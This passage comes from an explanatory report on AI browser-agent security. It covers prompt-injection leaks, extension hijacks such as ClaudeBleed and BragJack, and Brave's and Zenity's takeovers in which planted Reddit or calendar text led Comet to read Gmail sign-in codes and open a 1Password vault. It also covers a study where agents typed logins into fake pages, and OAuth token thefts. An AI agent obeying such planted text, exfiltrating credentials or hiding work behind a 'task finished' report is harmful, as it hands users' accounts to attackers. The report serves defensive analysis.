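Leaks were most common on the imitation Google Forms, where the attacker could control the whole page. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs there, compared with 12 to 20 of 30 on each of the other four sites, where the attacker could generally only post a message. Forms are also meant to be filled in, which may explain part of the difference.

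Data can also leak without an attacker. Wang and colleagues put a private page in a frame and asked BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box. BrowserOS copied private data from the frame in every run. The researchers saw no leaks when the user visited two separate pages in turn and neither contained planted text. Without an attacker, a leak seems to require a page that mixes content from two sites and a request that covers all of it.

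The figures for Atlas and Comet come from hand-written attacks on imitation pages, so they don't predict how often a user of either product would lose data, but they are still too high to dismiss. In June 2026, The Hacker News reported that LayerX, a security vendor, had tricked all six AI browsers and assistants it tested into sending a user's credentials to an attacker.

### Sorting the failures by where data moves

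*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, offers a way to sort these failures by dividing an AI browser's surroundings into four trust zones. The chat context holds the agent's conversation and working state. Third-party servers run the model. Browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each with its own private data. The external network is everything else, including the attacker's pages.

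Trail of Bits then names four classes of violation, according to which way data moves between the zones.

| Class | What moves | Example from Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Outside text enters the chat context | A document leads the agent to recommend an invented company |
| CTX_IN (context in) | Private data from a website enters the chat context | The agent opens a site with the user's cookies and reads the user's name |
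| REV_CTX_IN (reverse context in) | Data from the chat context changes the user's state at a website or in the browser | The agent signs the user in to an account that belongs to the attacker |
| CTX_OUT (context out) | Data from the chat context leaves in an outside request | The agent opens a web address that contains details from the chat |

In the theft from Atlas, the planted text entered the agent's context (INJECTION), the framed page's content followed (CTX_IN), and the form sent that content out (CTX_OUT). Blocking any one of these steps would have stopped the theft. A forged action combines INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN, in which the agent uses what it has read to change something on another site. It doesn't need CTX_OUT, so a defence that only checks for private data leaving the browser could miss it.

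The attack that signs the user in to the attacker's account is unusual because it doesn't expose the user's credentials, so checking whether the agent has leaked a password would not detect it. The attacker supplies a sign-in link, the agent opens it while summarising a page, and the user may then unknowingly enter private information into the attacker's account.

Trail of Bits did not name the products it attacked, because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, and it published no success rates. Its classes are therefore more useful for finding weak points in a design than for comparing browsers.

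### Malicious extensions as another way into the session

A malicious browser extension can command an agent directly, however well the model resists instructions on web pages. In May 2026, LayerX reported a flaw called ClaudeBleed in Claude's Chrome extension. According to CyberScoop, any extension, even one with no special permissions, could send commands to Claude because Claude's extension did not check who was running the script that sent them. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* reports that LayerX used the flaw to share a private Google Drive file and summarise Gmail messages. Anthropic released a patch on 6 May, and LayerX said it got around the patch within three hours. In mid-July, Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) still described the weakness in the present tense.

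The BragJack attack, published in September 2026, worked against the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. Gal Weizman of Forever Security used an extension with the permissions of an ordinary ad blocker to take over web components that the agents trusted. On Comet, he had the agent summarise the five latest emails in a test mailbox and send the summary to another address, according to Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome*. The victim must first install the malicious extension, and Weizman knew of no real attacks. Google fixed Chrome in January and Microsoft fixed Edge in July, according to Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*.

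BragJack also shows how quickly the Washington results can go out of date. Copilot in Edge could not act on pages in early 2026, but the version Weizman attacked had a mode for taking actions. Users who chose Edge because it scored well in the earlier test may now have a more powerful agent.

### Who decides which sites an agent may connect

Trail of Bits proposes that the browser keep a list of every site whose content has entered the chat and restrict the agent's requests by a fixed rule. If the list is empty, the agent could send requests anywhere. If it has one site, the agent could send requests only to that site, and if it has two or more, the agent could send none. This would stop data from a mailbox reaching a hostile page, but it would also stop an agent from copying a delivery date from a shop into a calendar. Trail of Bits also suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser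 without the user's cookies, which would be similarly inconvenient.

Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, labels each piece of data with the site it came from and keeps the label when the agent rewrites the data. If the agent tries to write the data on a different site, the browser stops and asks the user. SOPGuard cut leaks to zero on the researchers' own benchmark and added 2 to 6 per cent to running time, with no significant loss in completed tasks. In everyday use, however, it relies on people reading the warnings. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research that found people often miss warnings and grow careless when they see too many.

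Google relies mainly on other models to decide what the agent may do. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the company's design. It was published on 8 December 2025, before the Washington test, so it addresses the general criticism and not the study. The design's Agent Origin Sets divide the sites in a task into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. A separate gating function, which never sees untrusted page content, decides which sites are relevant. The model receives nothing from other sites, even when they appear in frames. Even if planted text took control of the agent, the agent could move data only to sites where it is allowed to click and type.

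Google's User Alignment Critic is a separate model that checks each action before Chrome carries it out. It receives a description of the proposed action but not the raw page content, so an attacker can't influence it directly with text planted on the page. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic rejects it and the agent must plan again. Chrome also lets the model write only known public web addresses, because an address can carry stolen data. It asks the user to confirm some sensitive actions.

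Isolating the critic also limits its information about what is happening on the page. If a user asks for a summary and the agent proposes to type one into a form, the critic may approve the action because it has no information about who owns the form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner raise a similar doubt about the origin sets, since Google has not explained exactly how it judges relevance or how well that judgement withstands hostile input.

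Google had not built the whole design by December 2025. Parker presents the critic as one of the new layers, but says the first version of the origin sets tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and write. Google had not yet added the separate read-only list. This may be why Gemini read a frame from another domain in the Washington test a few weeks later. Or the gating function might have allowed the frame because the tester had asked about the page's contents.

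Auto Browse, the Chrome feature that lets Gemini act on pages, began rolling out in late January 2026. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), published in August, describes the critic as part of Auto Browse. It also describes Google as "extending" Chrome's site isolation to limit agents to relevant sites, but does not mention the read-only list. The critic therefore appears to have shipped, but it is unclear whether the full origin sets have.

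Google tests these defences with its own automated attacks and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for a serious breach. It has published no success rates for either defence, and nobody outside Google appears to have published a test of them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried only a simple page instruction on Gemini, and Weizman's extension sent commands directly to Chrome, so it didn't have to fool the agent. An outside test should plant instructions on a site that the user's task requires, because the origin sets would let the agent read and write there and the critic would have to catch the attack.

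## Email codes and password managers: account takeovers shown in Perplexity's Comet

Someone with access to a person's mailbox or password manager can get into their other accounts, so an agent that leaks data from either can do much more harm than one that leaks a single fact. Two security teams have demonstrated this on Perplexity's browser, Comet. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, from August 2025, describes an attack that began with a request to summarise a web page and gave a stranger access to the user's Perplexity account. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, from March 2026, describes an attack in which Comet opened a user's 1Password vault and gave away a stored login, then control of the whole account. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, and Zenity sells protection for AI agents.

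| | Brave's demonstration | Zenity's demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in accounts | Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit | A calendar, and 1Password through its browser extension |
| Password vault | Not involved | Unlocked, with automatic sign-in to the web version switched on |
| What the user asked for | A summary of a Reddit page | Help with a meeting invitation |
| Where the planted text was | In a comment, hidden behind a spoiler tag | Far down in the invitation's description |
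| What the user saw | Nothing to approve after the first click | A report that the task was finished, while the work ran in the background |
| What the attacker gained | An email address and a working one-time code | A stored username and password, then the 1Password account |

### A sign-in code read from Gmail

Perplexity emails users a code to sign in, and in Brave's attack that code and the user's email address were enough, without a password. Comet treated a planted Reddit comment as an instruction. It found the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a new code, read it in Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then sign in as the user from another computer.

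The attack worked only if the attacker saw the reply and used the code before it expired. Anyone else reading the thread could have used the code too.

Brave reported the attack on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity released a first fix two days later. Brave tested the fix the next day and found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the attack no longer worked, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. Further testing then showed that Perplexity had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

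PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes a simpler account from Perplexity's head of communications: "This vulnerability is fixed." Both accounts may be true if Perplexity had blocked the version that Brave first demonstrated but a variation still worked. In October 2025, Brave disclosed two more flaws in browser agents. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, could not tell from Brave's post whether the vendors had fixed either.

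Chaikin and Sahib suggest several defences, and the most useful one here is to give the agent only the access its task requires. Summarising a Reddit page doesn't require Gmail, and if Comet had been unable to open the mailbox during that task, the theft would have failed even after the model followed the planted instructions. Chaikin and Sahib also want the browser to check each proposed action against the user's request, and to ask the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email. Asking before Comet posted its reply would have given the user a last chance to keep the code private.

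### An unlocked 1Password vault

In September 2025, Perplexity and 1Password announced a partnership that brought 1Password's extension to Comet. SecurityBrief UK reported that 1Password's Anand Srinivas described it as an example of AI and security designed together from the start. Zenity's researchers had already made Comet open and send out files from a user's computer, and they wanted to know whether they could get into a password vault the same way.

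1Password protects each account with a password that the user chooses and a Secret Key, which is a long value that the user's device generates and that 1Password cannot recover. Signing in on a new device requires both, so a stolen password isn't enough.

By default, the 1Password extension automatically signs the user in to 1Password's website when the extension is unlocked. In the configuration Zenity tested, it could stay unlocked for up to eight hours, and during that time Comet could enter the vault without knowing either of these secrets.

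In the first version of the attack, Comet revealed one saved password and sent it with the username to Zenity's server, in a request the browser handled as an ordinary page visit. In the second version, the extension filled in the old account password, and Comet changed it to one the attacker had chosen. Comet also copied the Secret Key from the Emergency Kit, a document that helps owners get back into their accounts. The attacker could then sign in elsewhere, and the owner no longer knew the password.

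Zenity calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the user first has to ask Comet to handle the invitation. That is an ordinary request, so needing it offers little protection. SC Media reports that the researchers could steal every password in the vault. The published demonstration stole a single login, and the other passwords became available when the attacker took over the account.

In *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) argue that the attack did not bypass 1Password's security controls. They note that the extension gives access to only one item at a time and cannot export a whole vault. This limit would slow the first version of the attack but would not help much after the second. The extension's address check made no difference because Comet was on 1Password's real site.

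According to Zenity, a second factor on the 1Password account would have kept the attacker from signing in, even with the new password and the Secret Key. The attacker would still have changed the owner's password. In companies that use single sign-on, where employees sign in through one central account, an employee could not have reset the password without an administrator's approval. Neither measure would have stopped Comet from reading logins in the open vault.

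### What 1Password and Perplexity changed

Zenity reported the attack to both companies on 3 November 2025. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, and Zenity reports that 1Password traced the cause to the way Comet executes actions. But on 30 January 2026, 1Password gave users a way to turn off automatic sign-in to the web vault. Users can also set the extension to require their approval before it fills in a login, in a window that the agent cannot see.

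Zenity says the attack would have failed with both protections on. But automatic sign-in and the long unlock period were still the defaults when it published its findings, so the protections helped only users who had changed their settings.

In a separate advisory, 1Password describes another problem with automatic sign-in. The extension would give sign-in details to any page on 1Password's domains, including marketing pages hosted on other companies' platforms. 1Password has since restricted this to the pages that handle sign-in, and says no attacker had compromised the marketing pages. The change probably would not have stopped Zenity's attack, because Comet used the genuine sign-in page.

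By 13 February 2026, Perplexity had improved Comet's detection of this kind of planted text, made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation, and added a setting that keeps the agent off any site the user lists. Zenity considers the setting the strongest of the three changes, because it works whatever the planted text leads the model to do. Blocking 1Password's site would have prevented the whole attack, but the user has to add the site by hand. Blocking a mailbox is less practical, since many people want an agent to help with their email.

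Zenity says it worked with both companies to validate the changes, but it doesn't report repeating the vault attack after February. It does describe retesting the earlier attack on local files, according to VPN Central's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*. Perplexity had blocked the agent from opening those files, but Zenity got around the block on 27 January. Perplexity released another patch on 11 February, and two days later Zenity confirmed that the attack in its report no longer worked.

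Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a later summary of its research, lists two ways around the file block. Even a rule in code can leave another route open, so the new list of blocked sites also needs testing for workarounds.

Other tests of Comet don't show whether the vault attack still works. LayerX told the vendors of six AI browsers and assistants about its attack between October 2025 and January 2026, before Perplexity's changes. Perplexity closed LayerX's report without a fix, according to Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026). In June 2026, after the changes, Comet still followed instructions in planted text in tests by Wang and colleagues, but those tests didn't involve a password vault.

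### How one mailbox can open nine accounts

Many services send password resets by email, so anyone who can read a mailbox can take over the accounts that depend on it, even if each has a strong, unique password. A password vault is at least as valuable to an attacker, because it holds the passwords themselves and often recovery codes and API keys.

Suppose a woman has ten accounts: her mailbox, her password vault and eight others, including a shop, a social network, a work chat and her phone company. She can reset the passwords for those eight by email. She can't reset the vault's password that way, but the vault stores the passwords for the other nine accounts. None of the ten has a second factor.

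Suppose a user has a mailbox, a password manager and eight other accounts that can be reset by email. An attacker who learns the mailbox password can sign in, use old receipts and newsletters to identify the eight services, request a password reset from each and open the reset emails. The attacker then controls nine accounts. An attacker who takes over the password manager instead gets the passwords for the other nine accounts and controls all ten.

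Now suppose she protects the mailbox and the vault with hardware keys or passkeys. Both hold a private key, and a hardware key is a small device that signs a request only when someone touches it. An attacker who has her mailbox password can no longer sign in from another computer or read the reset messages. An attacker who has only the vault's password and Secret Key can no longer open the vault. She loses no accounts in either case.

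This result depends on how she sets up the two accounts. If the mailbox still accepts a password and a texted code as a fallback, an attacker can use those instead of the passkey. She should also keep the mailbox's passkey outside the vault, on her phone or a hardware key, because otherwise anyone who takes over the vault may get into the mailbox too.

Keys offer much less protection against an agent that already has access to her mailbox. A mail service doesn't require the key each time it displays a message, so planted text could still lead the agent to request eight resets and pass on the links or codes, and she could lose the same eight accounts. The attacker could use the mailbox itself only through the agent and only until the session ended. To prevent a lasting takeover, the mail service should require the key again before anyone changes the password or adds a new way to sign in.

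### When an agent can read the second factor

A second factor works because someone who steals the password shouldn't also be able to get the code. An emailed code loses this advantage when the mailbox is open in the agent's browser. If password resets go to the same mailbox, the agent can reset the password and read the code, so access to the mailbox is in practice the account's only factor.

Zenity demonstrated this with Claude in Chrome, in research it presented at Black Hat in August 2026. The user was signed in to Gmail and asked Claude to summarise recent emails, but an attacker had planted text in one of them. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the attacker could start a sign-in or password reset at Slack or X, have Claude watch Gmail for the code, and use it to finish. SC Media also reports that Claude could get into accounts with multi-factor authentication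 by waiting for emailed codes.

According to Zenity, the attack also took over the user's Claude account, with a second copy of Claude carrying out the password resets. It worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting, which casts serious doubt on confirmation as a defence. The attack probably succeeded in this mode because Claude can run code in web pages, so a single action that looks harmless to the user can do much more.

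Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic classed them as "informative", and SecurityWeek wrote in August that they remained unpatched. SC Media reports that, of the five vendors in the wider study, only Google fixed everything Zenity reported. The others said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or did not consider them worth fixing.

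Moving codes out of the mailbox helps if they go somewhere the agent can't read. A browser agent normally has no access to an authenticator app on a phone. Text messages are less safe if the user also reads them in a browser tab or a desktop program. If a password manager also generates one-time codes, an agent in an open vault may find the password and the code together. 1Password has a separate tool that signs Claude in without showing it the password or the code, but the tool does not yet support passkeys.

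### Demonstrations, but no confirmed thefts

Brave and Zenity each showed a complete attack on a real product, which is good evidence that a takeover was possible on the version they used. Neither published a success rate or said how many attempts had failed, so their demonstrations can't be used to estimate how often such an attack would work on an ordinary user, let alone how often criminals try one.

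Both companies also benefit commercially when other companies' AI browsers are judged unsafe. But the vendors' responses make it unlikely that the two firms invented the problem. Perplexity changed Comet after both reports. 1Password denied any flaw in its own product but agreed that an agent could sign in to an unlocked vault and view items or change settings.

Accounts of Zenity's wider study are less consistent. Gulf News, in *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, reports that the study found more than 20 security issues, including an unapproved Amazon order, and that OpenAI's Atlas had the strongest protections. SC Media reports that Gemini in Chrome was the only one to do well. Without success rates, readers can't tell which ranking is right.

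A limited search of news reports and a public incident monitor, up to October 2026, found no confirmed theft of credentials from a real user through Comet or any other browser agent. The news reports covered researchers' tests, such as the LayerX attack described in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*, an entry in the security vendor PointGuard AI's list of incidents, notes that Zenity's research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

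Someone who only counted entries in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, could mistake two demonstrations by Zenity for crimes. The OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) is about Zenity's 1Password demonstration and identifies no victim. The OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) lists spam sent to WhatsApp contacts as harm to users, although the spam was part of another Zenity demonstration.

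The lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that users are safe. Gulf News describes AI browser adoption as modest, so criminals may have had little reason to target these browsers. A theft would also be hard to trace to an agent, because the requests come from the user's browser and the user may see only a completed task. If the account is taken over later, the cause could look like ordinary phishing or a reused password. An investigator would probably need to match the agent's action log with the service's sign-in records to confirm that the agent was involved.

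## Sign-in that hides the password from the model: ChatGPT Work and 1Password for Claude

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and 1Password each released a way for an agent to work in an account without the password entering the model's context. The two designs send the password by different routes and check the login page differently.

### The sign-in form in ChatGPT Work

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, uses a cloud browser that runs on a remote computer. In July 2026, OpenAI limited this browser to public pages, and a task stopped if a site required a login. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers could sign in to some websites from 25 August.

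Suppose a user asks the agent to compare tariffs in their electricity account. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before it opens a new site. When the agent reaches the login page, it pauses, and a second model checks the sign-in request and its destination for signs of phishing. The user sees the site's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page. They then enter their username, password and any security code the site requires in a separate form. The form sends the credentials directly to the remote browser, and the agent resumes work in the signed-in account.

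OpenAI says the model can't see the username or password and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. It doesn't explicitly say the same about the security code, though a code is of very little use once it has been used. The password still passes through a browser on a computer that OpenAI runs, so the user has to trust OpenAI as well as the website.

OpenAI gives no figures for how often the second model misses a fake page. If that model shares other recent models' weakness at judging web addresses, the user may have to spot a wrong address in the preview.

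MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes mixed results just after launch. Sign-in didn't work in Safari on a Mac, and some websites blocked it. It worked on an iPhone, and the reviewer could then use the same signed-in sites from the Mac. The session is evidently tied to the ChatGPT account, so someone who broke into that account might be able to direct the agent on every site where it was still signed in.

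### How 1Password fills a login for Claude

1Password for Claude is a credential broker. In October 2025, 1Password launched a forerunner for developers with Browserbase, a cloud-browser company (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Cohen and Culea (2026) announced the Claude version on 16 July 2026 in *1Password for Claude*. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes it as a beta for paying users of the Claude Mac app, who also need Claude's Chrome extension.

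The user first pairs the Claude app with 1Password, which checks the app's digital signature to confirm it is genuine. When Claude reaches a login page, it requests a login from 1Password and can include a reason. 1Password treats the request as untrusted, which is sensible because planted text could have misled Claude. The user sees which login Claude requested and can approve it, choose another or refuse.

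After approval, 1Password's desktop app sends the login over an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension. As with ordinary autofill, the extension fills it in only if the page matches a website saved with that login. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in and submits the form. If submission fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude starts reading the page again.

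The pause is necessary because Claude for Chrome read a masked password field in the University of Washington test. The pause works only if Claude's software stops reading the page, so the user has to trust Anthropic at this step.

According to 1Password's security documentation, Claude receives the title, the username or email address, and the saved websites of each login the user approves. Cohen and Culea's claim that Claude never sees the vault item is therefore slightly too strong.

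1Password's Agentic Mode hides the extension's interface while an agent controls the browser, even if the user hasn't set up the Claude integration. This should make an attack like Zenity's vault takeover harder. But the mode works only with compatible agents, and Cohen and Culea don't say whether Comet is one.

1Password also requires cryptographic proof that each request comes from a registered Claude session, because any browser extension could try to contact 1Password's extension. A malicious extension that had taken control of Claude, as in ClaudeBleed, might still get Claude to make a request that passes this check. The user would then have to notice that the task didn't require a login.

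1Password later opened the system to other agents, including ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's dots, according to Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over to your preferred AI agent*. Dots are assistants in ChatGPT that keep working between chats. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that dots have been able to sign in with saved logins since 2 December 2026, after the user approves.

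### Where the password goes and how long the session lasts

| Stage | ChatGPT Work | 1Password for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Before sign-in | The user knows the password or keeps it in a password manager | The password sits encrypted in the user's vault |
| On the way to the page | It goes from OpenAI's form to the remote browser; the model can't see it | It goes between 1Password's own programs on the Mac; Claude can't read it |
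| On the login page | The website and any scripts on the page can read it | The website and any scripts on the page can read it; Claude has stopped looking |
| After sign-in | OpenAI says ChatGPT keeps no copy | The extension keeps an encrypted copy in memory until the task ends or the browser closes, for nine hours at most |
| Signed-in session | Stays in the cloud browser until it expires or the user clears it | Stays in the user's Chrome until it expires or the user signs out |
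| How to end the session | Clear the site's data in ChatGPT's cloud-browser settings | Sign out on the website or clear its cookies in Chrome |

The nine-hour limit applies to 1Password's copy of the login, while the website's settings determine how long the session lasts. Anthropic says Claude's access ends when the task is complete, but that likewise means access to the credential. Neither company describes signing Claude out of the website when a task ends.

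### User takeover and Google's password rule

OpenAI's earlier agents used a simpler method. Operator, released in 2025, became part of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since retired in favour of ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains that the agent paused at a login page and the user took control of the remote browser to type the password. OpenAI captured no screenshots while the user had control. The cookies remained afterwards, as they do in ChatGPT Work.

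Takeover hid the user's typing from the agent, but the agent might have been able to read a password still in the form when the user returned control. The user also had to recognise a fake page without the separate check that OpenAI later added.

ChatGPT Work still lets the user take over when the agent gets stuck, for example at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots. In its current guide, OpenAI makes no promise about screenshots during takeover and tells users to enter credentials in the sign-in form, so the form is the safer place for a password.

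Google's approach in Chrome is closer to 1Password's. Parker wrote in December 2025 that the model has no direct access to stored passwords, and that the agent needs the user's confirmation before Chrome signs in through Google Password Manager. The agent also asks before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banks. Chrome checks for these sites against a fixed list, so a page can't bypass the check by manipulating the model. Once Chrome has signed in, though, the session is in the user's everyday browser, along with all their other sessions.

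### Giving the passwords to one agent in a team

A developer could also divide the work among several agents and let only one of them handle passwords. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) tested this at New York University Abu Dhabi by comparing a single agent that had every tool with a team of seven agents. The team's dispatcher passed each request to one of five specialists, such as a shopper or a file handler. Only a credential manager could read the passwords saved in the browser.

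In the password test, the user asked the agent to reply to an email and visit the product link in it. The link led to a fake Amazon login page at a different address. The attacker controlled web content but had no access to the user's computer or the agents' code. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each with ordinary instructions, with stricter security instructions and with an extra planning step, for 288 runs in all.

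The attacker received the full login in 241 runs. The published percentages work out to 130 of 144 runs for the team and 111 of 144 for the single agent, so the separation didn't protect the login. Most of the difference came from GPT-5.4, which leaked the full login in 11 per cent of runs as a single agent and 69 per cent as a team. The other three models leaked it in at least 92 per cent of runs in both setups.

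The credential manager typed the password into the fake page because the shopping agent had asked for an Amazon login. Malla and Siby attribute this to trust between agents and to each agent seeing only part of the task. By the time the request reached the credential manager, it no longer indicated that the page came from a link in an email.

The stricter instructions told the credential manager to enter passwords only in the intended password field, but a fake login page also has a password field. They didn't tell it to compare the page's address with the saved one. The leak rate fell from 92 to 58 per cent for the GPT-5.4 team and from 100 to 75 per cent for the GPT-5.2 team, but hardly changed for the Claude teams. In some runs, an agent noticed the mismatch, found no login saved for the fake address, and submitted the Amazon login anyway.

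1Password's extension uses code to compare the addresses, so it should have refused to fill in this page. The study also had no person approving each login. Its results are therefore evidence against relying on a model as the only guard, but not against credential brokers in general. Malla and Siby likewise call for fixed controls that don't depend on the model's judgement.

The researchers also tested stealing a live session. When a shop's checkout failed, a planted forum post offered a fake fix that led the agents to send the shop's session data to the attacker. The credential manager was not involved because the attack didn't need a password. The team of agents leaked the data in about 89 of 144 runs, and the single agent in about 69.

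The team leaked more often than the single agent with three of the models, most clearly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which leaked in 58 per cent of team runs and 6 per cent of single-agent runs. GPT-5.2 leaked less often as a team, but when its teams didn't leak, it was usually because an agent wrongly treated a tool as unavailable.

These conditions favoured the attacker because the shop supplied its session data in a convenient form and the user had told the agents to look online for fixes. Newer models have also replaced all four that the researchers tested.

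### The session stays in the agent's hands

The main objection to ChatGPT Work's sign-in and to 1Password for Claude is that they protect the password but leave the agent in control of the signed-in session. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the session cookie stays in OpenAI's cloud browser after the user signs in. 1Password acknowledges that its guarantees don't cover "the agent's behavior once a session exists".

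Even when every protection around the password works, the agent can still go beyond what the user allowed. For example, the user might approve a login to the electricity account, and the agent might then read a planted message there and change the bank details for refunds.

Hiding the password is still worthwhile. An attacker can keep a stolen password for months and try it on other sites, while a session works on one site and eventually ends. Many websites also ask for the current password before letting anyone change it, and an agent that has never seen the password can't type it in.

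OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on further safeguards once the agent is inside an account. ChatGPT is supposed to ask before a booking, a payment or another step that is hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports that planted instructions succeeded less than 0.08 per cent of the time in the company's own tests with Claude Opus 4.8. Those tests used attack techniques Anthropic already knew about, so the figure is a poor guide to new ones. Anthropic used to block financial sites, but Claude now asks permission before opening them, so a user could let it into a bank account, although Anthropic strongly advises against this.

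### How far separate cookies, clearing, short sessions and narrow accounts help

Separate cookies limit ChatGPT Work to the accounts that the user has signed in to through the cloud browser. Because these sessions persist, the protection weakens as the user signs in to more accounts. After a month, the browser may be signed in to the electricity account, a shop and a mailbox, and text planted in one could lead the agent to another.

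Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Chrome extension don't have this separation. In October 2026, OpenAI expanded what its extension could do on sites where the user is already signed in, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, which gives similar protection as long as the user never signs in to such an account there.

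A ChatGPT Work user can clear sessions by site, for example removing an email login while keeping a shopping one. The user has to remember to do this, and it can't undo anything the agent has already done. It also deletes only the cloud browser's copy of the cookie. If someone else has copied the cookie, the user may need to sign out of all sessions on the website itself.

Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen cookie works, and they help protect accounts from planted text that the agent reads after the session has expired. They do little against an attack that finishes within a single task, as Brave's attack on Comet did. More frequent sign-ins also mean more approval prompts, which people may stop reading carefully.

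Accounts with limited permissions give the strongest protection, because the website enforces the limits whatever the model does. A business could give an agent its own login to the accounting software, with permission to read invoices but not to pay them. Planted text could then trick the agent into exposing the invoices, but not into moving money through that account. Many consumer sites offer only one login, which has full access. For email, a user can forward the bills the agent needs to a second mailbox that can't be used to reset any other account.

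## OAuth tokens held by AI tools: the Context.ai and Vercel breach

OAuth gives a tool a token instead of the user's password, but the company that makes the tool usually keeps the token on a server, where an intruder can copy it. That appears to be how an attack on Context.ai, which made AI office software, led to a breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for developers. The attacker stole tokens that people had granted on purpose and did not need to deceive an AI agent, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would not have prevented the theft.

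### From an "Allow All" grant to customers' keys

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and one feature let them act in a user's other applications. In its *Security Update* (19 April 2026), Context.ai says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer. Context.ai also says that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed such a broad grant. Vercel's bulletin doesn't address that claim.

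In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS). It brought in the security company CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and closed both the environment and the office suite. In April, after receiving information from Vercel, it concluded that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. The shutdown would not have cancelled any tokens the intruder had copied, and Google would have continued to accept them until they expired or someone revoked them.

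According to Vercel (2026), the attacker next took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into one of Vercel's internal environments. The attacker then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which often hold API keys and database passwords. Vercel encrypts all environment variables, but customers could mark some as "sensitive" so that nobody could read the values back. The attacker read variables that were not marked "sensitive".

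Neither company lists the scopes in the grant or explains how a token led to control of the whole Google account. An ordinary OAuth token doesn't reveal the password. If the grant included access to email, the attacker could have read sign-in codes or reset links, much as Comet did in Brave's demonstration, but this is only a guess.

How the intruder first got into Context.ai is also uncertain. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* traces the breach to an employee who downloaded a cheat for the online game Roblox, which came with password-stealing malware called Lumma Stealer. Trend Micro also names Lumma Stealer and dates the infection to about February 2026. Context.ai mentions no malware in its statement.

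The attacker's identity is also unclear. According to ITPro's *Everything we know about the Vercel data breach so far*, someone using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters offered the data for sale and demanded $2 million from Vercel. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, thought the seller was probably an impostor.

Vercel first notified a limited group of customers, later found a few more affected accounts, and closed the incident on 16 October 2026. It warned that the theft from Context.ai might affect hundreds of users at many organisations. Neither company says when the Vercel employee's token stopped working. In Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security reports that Google had deleted the account behind the application, which probably invalidated all its tokens. He also found it suspicious that Context.ai's Chrome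 extension had left Google's store on 27 March, although Context.ai closed the product that month, which could explain the removal.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

A larger theft eight months earlier involved Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Google's threat intelligence team, report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that an attacker used Drift's OAuth tokens to export large amounts of this data between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

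The attacker mainly wanted more credentials, and searched the exported records for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. A token that can only read customer records can still give an attacker access to other systems if people have pasted secrets into those records.

| | Context.ai and Vercel | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted the access | A Vercel employee | Companies that connected Drift to Salesforce or Google Workspace |
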